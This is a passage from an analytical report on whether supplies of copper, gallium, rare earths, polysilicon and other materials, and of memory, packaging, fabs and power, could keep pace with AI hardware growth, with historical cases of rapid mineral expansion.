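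Companies also remember the last boom, which peaked in 2011. Copper exploration budgets then fell from $6.6 billion in 2012 to $3.3 billion in 2025. As with polysilicon, a high price can lead so many companies to build at once that the price collapses.

Governments add another risk, because a company can't move a mine after building it. Host countries often offer low taxes to attract a project and then raise them. Zambia increased its mining royalties in 2015, for example, and agreed to lower rates only after companies objected. Governments can also revoke permits, as Ecuador did in October 2025, when it withdrew the Loma Larga gold project's environmental license because of local protests over water, four months after granting it. Argentina has tried to reassure investors by guaranteeing large projects fixed tax rates for 30 years.

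Investment in critical minerals fell 9 percent in 2025, the first substantial decline since 2020, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Companies that specialize in lithium cut their investment by around 40 percent after oversupply pushed prices down, while copper companies raised theirs by 8 percent. Governments more than quadrupled their public finance commitments between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, according to the IEA.

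The leading technology companies could pay for copper mines if they had to, for instance by guaranteeing a price or paying for copper in advance. BloombergNEF's *Transition Metals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that closing the expected copper shortfall would cost $332 billion, while these companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 alone. Such deals would shorten the search for finance, but permits and construction would still take years.

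### The copper outlook

S&P Global expects copper demand to rise 50 percent by 2040, mostly because of power grids, electric vehicles, buildings and appliances. Its 2026 study compares this demand with supply from existing mines, recycling and planned projects.

| Millions of tons per year | 2025 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 28 | 33 | 42 |
| Data centers and their power supply (part of demand) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
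| Mine output | 23 | 27 | 22 |
| Recycled copper | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gap | About 0 | About 0 | 10 |

If supply fell short, the price would rise until some buyers used less and some companies produced more, so the gap is not a prediction that buyers will go without 10 million tons they are willing to pay for. The calculation also leaves out mines and expansions that nobody has planned yet, and it counts many planned projects at only 40 or 65 percent of capacity because some will fail. Google and mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan supported the study. S&P Global says the analysis is its own, but the mining companies would benefit from the faster permits the study recommends.

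The IEA also expects a shortfall, even though it expects demand to grow by only about 7 million tons by 2040, half as much as S&P Global does. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA projects that supply from existing and announced mines will fall about 25 percent short of demand in 2035. A year earlier, it projected a 30 percent shortfall.

Data centers account for about a tenth of the growth in copper demand that S&P Global forecasts. If they used no copper in 2040, demand would still exceed supply by 7.5 million tons. S&P Global expects data centers to use 1.7 to 2.7 million tons that year, depending mainly on how fast AI spreads and whether there is enough electricity.

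Other estimates for data centers are much lower. The IEA's 2025 estimate was 250,000 to 550,000 tons a year by 2030, according to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*. S&P Global expects 1.8 million, but its figure includes backup equipment and the power plants and lines that serve data centers. It also assumes 39 tons of copper per megawatt for a typical AI training center, compared with the industry's older rule of 27.

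### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some warnings about copper were badly exaggerated. Bonakdarpour and his colleagues repeat a 2022 calculation by S&P Global that the world would need to produce more copper in the next 12 years than in the previous 120. Mines produced over 600 million tons between 1970 and 2022 alone, so the calculation implies production of more than 50 million tons a year. S&P Global now expects demand of only 42 million tons in 2040, including the part that recycling can supply.

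Forecasts of a peak in mine output have also moved. S&P Global (2024) expected the peak in 2029. The IEA's 2025 outlook put it at about 24 million tons in 2028 or 2029, followed by a fall to below 19 million by 2035. S&P Global's latest forecast is a peak of 27 million tons in 2030. This method is almost bound to produce a peak a few years ahead, because old mines run down on a known schedule while companies have yet to plan many of the projects that will replace them.

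Saad Rahim, chief economist at the trading company Trafigura, predicted a deficit of 4 to 5 million tons by 2030, before counting another million tons of demand from data centers, according to City AM's *Trafigura*. S&P Global's 2026 figures show supply and demand roughly in balance that year.

The forecasters correctly predicted that copper prices would rise, and S&P Global reported record prices at the start of 2026. BloombergNEF finds that the severe shortfalls people expected a few years ago have largely eased for most metals, but not for copper.

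### Replacing copper with aluminum

Aluminum could close part of the gap. An aluminum cable weighs half as much as the copper one it replaces, so when copper costs four times as much per ton as aluminum, the metal in the aluminum cable costs an eighth as much. For many years, the industry expected buyers to start switching when copper's price reached 3.5 to 4 times aluminum's.

Switching from copper to aluminum has other drawbacks. The thicker cable needs more insulation and wider ducts. Aluminum also forms an oxide that conducts poorly, and it slowly deforms under pressure, so joints can loosen and overheat unless installers use suitable connectors. In a crowded AI server rack, thick cables would block airflow. S&P Global therefore describes copper as "non-negotiable" in dense AI facilities, although it expects optical fiber to replace some of the copper cables between racks, which would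 save 4 or 5 tons of copper per megawatt.

S&P Global thinks most of the easy replacements have already happened. It still sees room for more of them in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and buildings, which together use far more copper than data centers do.

S&P Global forecasts a copper shortfall of 10 million tons in 2040. Replacing all of that copper would take about 5 million tons of aluminum, around 7 percent of what the world's smelters make now. At 15 megawatt-hours per ton, smelting it would use 75 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about a quarter of a percent of the world's total. Aluminum could replace only some of the copper, because manufacturers would have to redesign products and some building codes favor copper.

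Aluminum also has supply risks. Before the war with Iran, the Middle East provided just under a fifth of the US supply and more than a tenth of the European Union's, according to the IEA. The war disrupted those exports and raised aluminum prices, which makes switching from copper less attractive.

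## Has the output of any mineral grown tenfold within a few years?

Yes. American magnesium output grew elevenfold between 1941 and 1943, and American uranium output grew more than tenfold in five years and then did so again in the next five. Both industries were tiny at the start, and the government bought most of what they made. Lithium and Indonesian nickel have come fairly close to tenfold growth in about a decade. At its average growth rate since 1900, world copper output takes about 75 years to grow tenfold.

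### The growth rates

To grow tenfold in *n* years, output has to multiply by 10 to the power 1/*n* each year. That means growth of 115 percent a year to do it in three years, 58 percent in five, and 26 percent in ten. The doubling time is about 0.3 × *n* years, so output that grows tenfold in five years doubles every year and a half.

| Case | Output at start, tons | Output at end, tons | Years | Growth | Average yearly growth | Doubling time |
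|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium, United States | 3,040 (1939) | 167,000 (1943) | 4 | 55-fold | 172% | 8 months |
| Titanium metal, United States | 9 (1948) | 15,600 (1957) | 9 | 1,700-fold | 129% | 10 months |
| The same, from a later start | 449 (1951) | 15,600 (1957) | 6 | 35-fold | 81% | 14 months |
| Uranium oxide, United States | 105 (1948) | 16,000 (1961) | 13 | 152-fold | 47% | 1.8 years |
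| Nickel, Indonesia | About 350,000 (2017) | 2,600,000 (2025) | 8 | 7-fold | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Lithium, world without the United States | About 32,500 (2015) | 290,000 (2025) | 10 | 9-fold | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Copper, world | About 500,000 (1900) | 23,000,000 (2025) | 125 | 46-fold | 3% | 23 years |

The uranium figures are government purchases by fiscal year, from Albrethsen and McGinley's *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (1982). The starting figures for lithium and nickel are calculated from national shares of output. The lithium shares come from a profile by IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute, and the nickel share, Indonesia's 16 percent of world output in 2017, comes from the magazine MINE. China's polysilicon capacity grew about 40 percent a year, which would place it between uranium and nickel.

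### Magnesium in the Second World War

World magnesium output rose tenfold between 1938 and 1943 because American output grew so much. Magnesium is a third lighter than aluminum, and wartime factories used it in aircraft and incendiary bombs.

Raw material was plentiful. A cubic mile of sea water contains 5.7 million tons of magnesium, enough for about 30 years at the 1943 rate, according to Time's *Revolution in Magnesium*. Companies also knew how to make the metal, which American producers got from natural brines and most foreign ones from ore, according to Ball's *Magnesium* (1944). The wartime program added plants that heated dolomite, a common rock, with ferrosilicon in a vacuum, a method that needed less electricity. Ford, Union Carbide and a Canadian company had already experimented with this method for three years, according to Time.

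The government financed most of the new magnesium plants, bought the metal and secured the electricity. A plant in Nevada used a third of the generating capacity of the nearby Boulder Dam and borrowed about 20,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for electrical conductors, according to a 1944 article reprinted on the website RF Cafe. The price of magnesium fell 30 percent between 1939 and 1943, so nobody could have predicted this growth from the usual estimates of how supply responds to price.

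Even this program's output peaked at about half its original target, partly because the military found other kinds of incendiary bombs and needed less magnesium. The War Production Board had set the target in February 1942 at 362,500 short tons (329,000 metric tons) a year, according to *Magnesium* (Wilson, 1943).

The industry soon had too much capacity. Time's *Dow Up, Jones Down* reported during the war that expected output exceeded requirements by about 21,000 tons a year, and that incendiaries used about 40 percent of the metal. Most of the demand disappeared when the war ended. The United States made 4,820 tons in 1946, 97 percent less than in 1943, and world output did not pass its wartime peak until 1973.

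### Titanium after 1948

Titanium ore is plentiful, but the metal is hard to extract because it binds oxygen tightly. In 1937, William Kroll of Luxembourg demonstrated a process that uses magnesium to free the titanium. The US Bureau of Mines started pilot work the next year and had made only two tons by 1947, according to the National Academies' *Background of the U.S. Titanium Industry*. DuPont opened the first commercial plant in 1948, so the rapid growth came after a decade of slow development.

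The growth rate from 1948 is high mainly because the industry started with nine tons, which a single new plant could multiply many times over. From 1951, when output was 449 tons, tenfold growth took three years. From 1953, output grew less than eightfold in four years.

Aircraft makers wanted titanium because it is strong, light and resistant to corrosion, but they could not use the whole supply. In 1957, American manufacturers used 7,460 tons, while the government's stockpile grew by about 9,550 tons. The government had spent an estimated $200 million to support titanium, according to ASM International, a society of materials engineers.

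In 1957, the Air Force warned titanium producers of a shortage. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson then decided to rely on missiles instead of manned aircraft, and customers canceled their orders. Output fell 73 percent in 1958. By 1959, titanium cost about a third as much as it had in 1953. Most of the companies that had entered the business later left it. The last American plant making titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, closed in 2024, according to Ewing's *Titanium and Titanium Dioxide* (2026).

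### Uranium from 1948 to 1961

Uranium is a better test of how fast mining can grow, because the United States had to find most of the ore first. At the end of 1946, the 15 vanadium-uranium mines on the Colorado Plateau employed 55 men and produced almost no uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which bought uranium for nuclear weapons, set out to build a uranium mining industry.

From 1948, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) guaranteed uranium ore prices for years ahead and paid extra for rich ore, hauling and the first output of new mines. It set up buying stations so prospectors could sell ore before there was a mill nearby. Several hundred government geologists searched for deposits and published what they found. The AEC also helped improve more than 1,200 miles of roads and shared its research on ore processing. It gave mill owners contracts of five years or more so they could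 recover the cost of their plants.

Vanadium could have held the program back. The best-known American uranium ores also contained vanadium, and mills could not always sell it. The AEC agreed to buy the surplus at a fixed price and took 28.6 million pounds, which the government later sold for slightly more than it had paid.

Purchases of uranium oxide rose from about 230,000 pounds in fiscal year 1949 to 2.9 million in 1954 and 30 million in 1959. The country's proven ore grew sixtyfold between 1948 and about 1957, according to Time. Reserves could grow that fast because hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the 1940s.

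The uranium industry was also small by the standards of metal mining. At the peak in 1960, American mills processed about 22,000 short tons of ore a day. The world's copper mines have to process about 600 times as much, assuming their ore contains 0.5 percent copper.

The program soon produced more uranium than the government needed. In October 1957, the AEC said further expansion was no longer in the government's interest, and the next year it limited its purchases to ore from deposits that companies had already developed. The program had spent almost $3 billion by the time it ended in 1970. Nuclear power plants later revived demand, and American output peaked at 43.7 million pounds in 1980. EIA's *U.S. uranium production fell to an all-time annual low in 2019* (2020) gives 2019 output as 174,000 pounds, which is less than the AEC bought in fiscal year 1948.

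The mills left behind large piles of radioactive waste, and builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, used some of it in construction. Congress began paying for repairs there in 1972 and ordered a wider cleanup in 1978. By 1982, the government had designated 24 old processing sites for cleanup. Many miners who had breathed radon in poorly ventilated mines died of lung cancer.

### Nickel and lithium

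Indonesia's nickel boom shows that fast growth is possible without a war. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it in the country. Chinese companies, which already knew how to process this type of ore, financed many of the new plants. Coal supplies most of Indonesia's electricity and keeps energy cheap, which S&P Global (2025) cites to explain the low costs of the country's copper mines. The nickel ore is also cheap to dig because it lies close to the surface, though miners often clear forest to reach it.

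The growth rate depends on the starting year. An earlier export ban reduced Indonesian output beginning in 2014, so part of the later growth was a recovery. According to Statista, output grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2023, which is about 15 percent a year.

World nickel output rose by about 80 percent between 2017 and 2025, far less than Indonesia's, while output outside Indonesia fell. According to *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), the average price dropped from $25,815 per ton in 2022 to about $15,000 in 2025, and Australian output fell 54 percent in 2025 after several companies idled their mines. The Indonesian government has since announced cuts in output for 2026.

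Some of the new Indonesian plants also recover cobalt from the nickel ore. Indonesia's cobalt output rose from 1,300 tons in 2015 to 49,300 in 2025, according to Mining Technology's *New project launches and ramp-ups set to lift Indonesia’s cobalt output*. That is an average increase of 44 percent a year, which shows how fast output of a by-product can grow when companies are expanding output of the main metal anyway.

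Lithium is the only case in the table in which output across nearly the whole world grew about ninefold in a decade. From 1994 to 2015, it had grown about 8 percent a year. Then electric cars and other battery uses drove up demand, and output rose 31 percent in 2025 alone, according to USGS (2026). Producers could extract lithium from salty groundwater and hard rock in many countries, and they knew how to process both.

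Some of the 2025 growth came from mines that companies had planned when prices were much higher. The price of battery-grade lithium carbonate fell from $63,700 per ton in 2022 to $9,000 in 2025, according to *Lithium* (Jaskula, 2026). Mali's lithium output rose twelvefold in 2025 after two mines opened there the year before, but the increase was only 8,630 tons, about an eighth of the world's growth.

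### How unusual these cases are

USGS covers more than 90 minerals and materials in its yearly summaries, and people remember magnesium and uranium because their output grew so much faster than the rest. By comparison, total American mineral output grew roughly fourfold between 1899 and 1929, according to NBER, an American economic research organization. That is about 5 percent a year, while the country was industrializing quickly.

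The growth rates also depend on the final year. Magnesium output grew 172 percent a year up to the wartime peak, but only 7 percent a year from 1939 to 1946.

Copper output grew quickly when the industry was small. American mines produced 27,000 tons in 1880 and 275,000 in 1900, a tenfold increase in 20 years. During the First World War, output rose 75 percent in two years, from 521,000 tons in 1914 to 910,000 in 1916, according to USGS's *U.S. Statistics for copper*. Growth has since slowed. World output rose only from 15.5 million tons in 2007 to 16.7 million in 2012, according to Engineering & Mining Journal, although prices were high for much of that time.

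World copper output rose by about 3 million tons between 2017 and 2025, more than the 2.25 million tons that Indonesia added in nickel. The copper increase was only 15 percent because the industry was already large.

Some government efforts failed to raise output at all. During the Second World War, the United States paid premiums for additional copper, lead and zinc, but its output of refined lead from ore fell 21 percent in 1943. Lead mining was still declining in 1945, when supply was well short of demand. The same government was raising magnesium output at record speed, so money and urgency were not enough to raise lead output.

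Many ventures also failed within the successful uranium program. Owners asked the AEC for purchase quotas for more than 2,500 properties. It granted quotas for only 800 and often refused the others because they had no developed ore. One company in Wyoming built a plant in 1956 to concentrate low-grade ore, but the process didn't work. The company never got a contract for a full-scale mill because it had too little ore and money. The AEC also offered a $10,000 bonus for 20 tons of exceptionally rich ore from a new mine, and only one company collected it in ten years.

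### Which materials in AI hardware could grow this fast?

The industries that grew fastest started small and had plentiful raw material, a known process and a buyer for the output. Cheap energy and weak environmental rules also helped. The table compares the main materials in AI hardware on the conditions that differ most between them. The number of years is how long present reserves would last at ten times today's output.

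| Material | World output per year | Raw material for ten times as much | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-grade polysilicon | Roughly 36,000 tons | Plentiful | Reaching the purity chipmakers require |
| Gallium | 900 tons | Alumina refineries already dissolve about 10,500 tons | Too few recovery units |
| Germanium | 165 tons in 2014 | Probably enough in zinc ore and coal | Too few recovery plants |
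| Rare earths | 390,000 tons | Over 20 years, but less for heavy rare earths | Separation plants, Chinese export rules |
| Helium | 190 million cubic meters | Only with much more gas production | Depends on natural gas plants |
| Silver | 26,000 tons | Mostly a by-product of other metals | Other metals would have to expand too |
| Copper | 23 million tons | About 4 years | Many large new mines |
| Gold | 3,300 tons | About 2 years | Few large discoveries |

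Chip-grade polysilicon and gallium have the most in common with wartime magnesium. Neither needs new mines at first, and companies already know how to make both. But a tenfold increase in gallium output would require recovering about 85 percent of the gallium that alumina refineries now dissolve, so nearly every refinery would need a recovery unit, including those whose ore contains little gallium. A fivefold increase would be much easier.

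Gallium producers also lack the guaranteed sales that magnesium and uranium producers had. Such a guarantee would be affordable, since 9,000 tons of gallium a year would cost about $2.8 billion at the Chinese price of about $310 per kilogram.

Rare-earth producers could expand separation without waiting for many new mines, though those outside China lack equipment and experience. Expansion would add to the surplus of cerium and lanthanum. A government could buy that surplus, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with vanadium. Production of heavy rare earths would be harder to expand because good ore is scarcer.

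Copper and gold are unlikely to repeat uranium's growth. Companies have searched for both metals for so long that they have probably found most of the rich ore near the surface. Guaranteeing purchases of either metal would also cost far more than it would for gallium. At the 2025 price, ten times today's copper output would cost about $2.2 trillion a year.

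## How far could AI hardware grow before minerals ran short?

AI hardware's yearly use of gallium could grow about ninefold, and its use of copper at least 20-fold, before equaling today's world output of each metal. At the current pace, that growth would take four or five years. AI companies are already limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, because AI chips take almost all that factories can provide.

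### More hardware and better hardware

Computing capacity equals the amount of hardware times the performance of each unit. If capacity is to rise a thousandfold and each unit performs ten times as well, the world needs a hundred times as much hardware.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which means it grows about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's data also hint that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

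How much of this growth comes from extra hardware depends on whether hardware is measured by the number of chips or the power they draw. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and leading chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth by 1.6 gives growth of about 1.6-fold a year in the number of chips, and dividing it by 1.4 gives about 1.8-fold a year in power draw.

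Recent sales fit the second figure better than the first. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing power of chips sold rose 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The number of chips rose only 1.2-fold, but their combined rated power doubled. Chip counts understate the growth in hardware because each chip has become larger. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies where the older H100 has one, and it draws 1,200 watts instead of 700. Power is also a better measure of copper demand, since cables, transformers and cooling equipment must be sized to match it. The calculations below therefore assume that hardware grows 1.8-fold a year.

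The table shows what these rates imply for larger increases in computing capacity.

| Growth in computing capacity | Years at the current pace | Gain in energy efficiency | Growth in hardware, by power | Growth in hardware, by number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times | 3 times |
| 100 times | 5 | 5 times | 18 times | 9 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.5 | 13 times | 80 times | 29 times |

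Under steady growth, yearly sales rise by the same factor as the installed total, and so does yearly demand for minerals. A slower buildup would need much less of these minerals each year. If yearly sales rose tenfold and then stayed level, installed hardware would reach a hundred times today's level after about 20 years, provided none of it wore out.

### The headroom for each material

If AI takes a share *s* of a material's yearly output, its use could grow by a factor of 1/*s* before it took all of that output. This factor is the material's headroom. With hardware growing 1.8-fold a year, AI would use up the headroom in ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln 1.8 years. For example, a share of 10 percent gives a headroom of 10, which would last about four years.

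The shares depend on how much hardware companies now install. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had a combined rated power of 2.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling, which gives about 21 gigawatts a year at that quarter's rate. If sales have since followed the trend, companies are now buying about 15 million chips a year, which need nearly 40 gigawatts.

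For copper, the industry's rule of 27 tons per megawatt then implies 1.1 million tons a year, or 5 percent of mine output. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to take far less, about 700,000 tons in total between now and 2030, not counting the grid, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over five years, that is 0.6 percent of mine output. At 27 tons per megawatt, 700,000 tons would be enough for only 26 gigawatts, so Wood Mackenzie must expect either much slower construction or much less copper per megawatt.

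The estimate for silicon is rougher. According to Epoch AI, AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers in 2025, or about 400,000. Packaging used about half a million more. Memory probably used several times as many wafers as logic, because each memory stack contains eight or more dies. In total, AI accelerators probably used 3 or 4 million of the roughly 128 million wafers sold in a year. The table uses an assumed share of 10 percent to allow for growth since then and for the other chips in an AI data center.

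A kilometer of ordinary optical fiber contains about five milligrams of germanium. If each gigawatt needed ten million kilometers of fiber and factories lost three-quarters of the germanium, AI would use about eight tons a year, or 5 percent of estimated 2014 output.

| Material | AI's share of yearly output | Headroom | Years until AI uses it up | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 11% | 9 | 4 | IEA, all data centers in 2030 |
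| Chip-grade polysilicon | 10% | 10 | 4 | Assumed share of chip wafers |
| Germanium | 5% | 20 | 5 | Assumed use of optical fiber |
| Copper, whole data centers | 0.6–5% | 20–160 | 5–9 | Wood Mackenzie and the industry's rule |
| Rare earths | 3% | 33 | 6 | IEA, all data centers in 2030 |
| Gold | 0.1–1.2% | 80–1,100 | 8–12 | Hardware measurements and the recent rise in electronics use |
| All polysilicon | 0.3% | 390 | 10 | Assumed share of chip wafers |
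| Copper, servers and accelerators only | 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 | Hardware measurements |

The IEA's shares are projections for every kind of data center in 2030, so they are probably too high for AI today. But companies may already be building faster than the IEA expected. Its copper estimate corresponds to about 17 gigawatts of new data centers a year, less than half the current pace of AI chip sales.

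How long the headroom lasts depends more on the growth rate of hardware than on the exact shares. If AI's real share of a material is a tenth of the figure in the table, the headroom is ten times as large, but growth of 1.8-fold a year uses up the difference in four years. If hardware grew 1.3-fold a year instead, a headroom of 20 would last 11 years rather than five.

### More supply, higher bids and leaner designs

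The table compares growing demand with constant supply. If output grows by a factor *g* each year, the time becomes ln(1/*s*) ÷ (ln 1.8 − ln *g*). Copper's long-run output growth of 2.5 percent a year would delay the earlier of the two dates by less than three months.

Faster expansion makes a difference for the materials that need no new mines. If chip-grade polysilicon production grew 40 percent a year, as China's total polysilicon capacity did, its headroom would last nine years instead of four. Gallium output could grow until refineries recovered all the gallium they now dissolve, about 10,500 tons a year. AI's use, roughly 100 tons based on the IEA's estimate of its share, could then rise almost a hundredfold. That would take about eight years, and gallium output would have to grow about 36 percent a year to keep up.

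Headroom is also calculated as if AI could take all of world output. Data center owners can outbid many other buyers because minerals make up so little of their costs. Latitude Media expects them to beat the energy industry in a direct contest for resources, at least in the short term. Charles Cooper of Wood Mackenzie told the Financial Times that the largest cloud companies were already "outbidding grid suppliers on things like transformer units," according to Tom's Hardware.

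That strategy can backfire, because a cloud company that outbids its own utility for transformers or for power-line copper may have to wait longer for electricity. If AI could get no more than a fifth of the world's copper, the lower headroom figure would fall from 20 to 4, and AI would use up that headroom in a little over two years.

The 1.8-fold growth already assumes that better designs will keep improving energy efficiency by 40 percent a year. If efficiency stopped improving, power would have to grow as fast as computing, and a 20-fold headroom would last just over three years. Some slowdown in efficiency gains is plausible, because part of the past gain in performance came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which shrank from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision further.

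Software can also get more work out of the same chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Such software gains would reduce mineral demand only if companies bought fewer chips as a result, and so far they have bought more.

Keeping chips longer would save a lot of material only after growth in purchases had slowed. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) modeled the footprint of AI video services and found that GPU lifespan affected mineral depletion more than any other input they varied. In their main growth scenario, the number of GPUs rises 44-fold by 2030 and mineral depletion rises almost exactly as much. But if hardware lasts five years and purchases grow 1.8-fold a year, replacements make up only about 5 percent of purchases.

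### Memory and packaging

The headroom calculation also works for manufactured parts. An AI chip needs a logic die, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging that joins the two. The leading type of packaging, CoWoS, places the logic die and memory side by side on a shared base. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers.

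Packaging and memory therefore had a headroom of at most 1.1, compared with about 8 for logic. More logic wafers could be diverted to AI from phones and computers. But AI already used almost all packaging and HBM, so output could grow only as fast as manufacturers added capacity.

Packaging capacity is a tight limit, but it can also grow quickly. CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Of the minerals with comparable records, only wartime magnesium and early titanium production grew that fast.

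Memory has been harder to expand. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" he had seen in 25 years in the industry. The companies that make HBM also make ordinary memory, so the shortage has spread to other products. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and other supply agreements now tie up about half of all memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent in 2026.

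This happened because memory makers were short of factories and equipment to turn wafers into chips, not because they lacked silicon; polysilicon was in surplus. AI buyers could outbid phone makers for existing capacity, but paying more could not get a new factory built within months.

### Factories, staff and money

Logic chips are the next limit. At 1.8-fold growth a year, AI would use up its eightfold headroom in about three and a half years, and long before then it would have to displace most other users of advanced chips. A new fabrication plant takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so companies would have to start building now to have the capacity in time.

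The report nonetheless concludes that, if investment continues, chip production is unlikely to stop the largest AI models from growing at current rates before 2030. This is partly because a leading company can take a larger share of the world's chips, which would let its models keep growing for a while even if total chip output did not keep pace. The forecast is therefore weak evidence of how fast total output can grow.

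Larger investments also take longer. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the time a company needs to get more computing power.

| How a company gets more computing power | Investment | Lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
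| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to a project's lead time. Epoch AI argues that this will slow growth, because investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one. Its simple extrapolation reaches a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times delay that to around 2035. Lead times can be shortened, however. The company xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when projects of that size normally took one to two years.

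An older analysis, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), also estimated that raw materials would become a constraint later than fabs. It estimated that about ten million GPUs would require new fabs, while about a billion would also require neon extraction, power plants and the training of engineers. Chip factories use neon gas in the lasers of some lithography machines.

A shortage of trained staff could limit chip output for longer than a shortage of equipment. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), concluded that too few skilled people make it unlikely that new manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 10³⁶ cumulative computing operations by 2034. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every AI chip ran nonstop, the total by the end of 2034 would be around 3 × 10³³ operations, about one three-hundredth of that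 ceiling. The staffing limit they describe would stop a much faster expansion than the present one, and they consider a significant expansion plausible.

Staff shortages can still delay particular factories. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* cites industry forecasts that the United States could be short of up to 157,000 chip workers by 2030. This could delay plans to make more chips in Arizona or Ohio, but most of the leading fabs are in Taiwan.

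Money may be a firmer limit. Epoch AI finds that the power AI chips draw per dollar has stayed roughly flat, so spending grows about as fast as power. It estimates that the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 cost about $51 billion. Growth since then suggests spending is now around $370 billion a year. Eighty times as much hardware would cost about $30 trillion a year, a quarter of today's world economy, unless chips became much cheaper per watt. Investors would presumably pay that only if AI had already made the economy much larger.

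### Electric power

Powering all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Adding this year's estimated sales brings the total to nearly 70 gigawatts. If that total kept growing 1.8-fold a year, in a little under seven years AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Copper's headroom, by the lower figure, would run out before then, but gold's would last longer.

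The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that energy will probably not prevent AI companies from scaling up before 2030. It considers current efforts sufficient for 10-gigawatt training runs, which would use about ten times as much power as the largest AI data center does today. But a few very large sites can get power even when the wider grid is short of it, especially if they build their own power plants.

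Many developers are using natural gas to power data centers. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) calls the resulting scramble for gas turbines the biggest consequence of the AI buildout. Turbine makers coat the hottest blades with a ceramic that contains yttrium, a rare earth that China has kept scarce. An yttrium shortage could therefore slow data centers by limiting their power supply, even if chip factories had all the yttrium they needed.

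Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of the electricity a data center receives, are another bottleneck. Demand for them has risen quickly in the 2020s, and manufacturers have struggled to expand as fast (Gordon, 2026, *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*). Data center executives named delays to such equipment among their most pressing mineral-related risks (World Economic Forum, 2025).

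### The Payne Institute and Lux Research

Two recent analyses seem to disagree about whether minerals will hold back data centers. *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* (Amoah, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by researchers led by the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, argues that the supply chain is in trouble and that the main constraints will be power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity rather than AI chips. *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth*, by the technology consultancy Lux Research, concludes that shortages of critical minerals will not hinder new data centers.

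The Payne view rests on *Mineral demand from AI data centers*, in which the same group modeled 20 materials from 2025 to 2035. The model covers servers, the power and cooling equipment around them, and the grid that supplies them. Copper makes up 82 to 83 percent of the total mass, and the grid uses 64 percent of the copper, according to Metal Radar's *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers*. The researchers find that the supply risk comes from processing minerals into particular forms rather than from the amount of raw material.

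Lux tested what it calls an aggressive scenario, in which the world's data center capacity doubles to 240 gigawatts by 2030. It found that this would require 10 percent or less of a year's world output of nearly all the materials. Its silicon estimate, about 30 tons per gigawatt, is close to the 34 tons in a gigawatt of A100s. Lux also notes that a gigawatt of solar panels takes 5,500 tons of silicon.

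Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. Lux counted only computing hardware, while the Payne researchers find most of the demand in buildings and electrical infrastructure. If the grid uses 64 percent of the copper and the industry's rule covers the other 36 percent, total copper use would be almost three times the rule's figure, and the lower headroom figure would fall from 20 to about 8. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it implies about 3 million tons of copper a year, nearly three times S&P Global's 2025 estimate for data centers and their power supply.

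Lux's scenario is also slower than the current trend. It adds 120 gigawatts by 2030, but if AI hardware kept growing 1.8-fold a year from 40 gigawatts, companies would add that much in less than two years. By late 2028, they would be adding 120 gigawatts a year. Lux thinks growth that fast is unlikely, partly because of local opposition and long waits for grid connections. It may well be right, but in that case limited power would be holding down demand for minerals by slowing construction.

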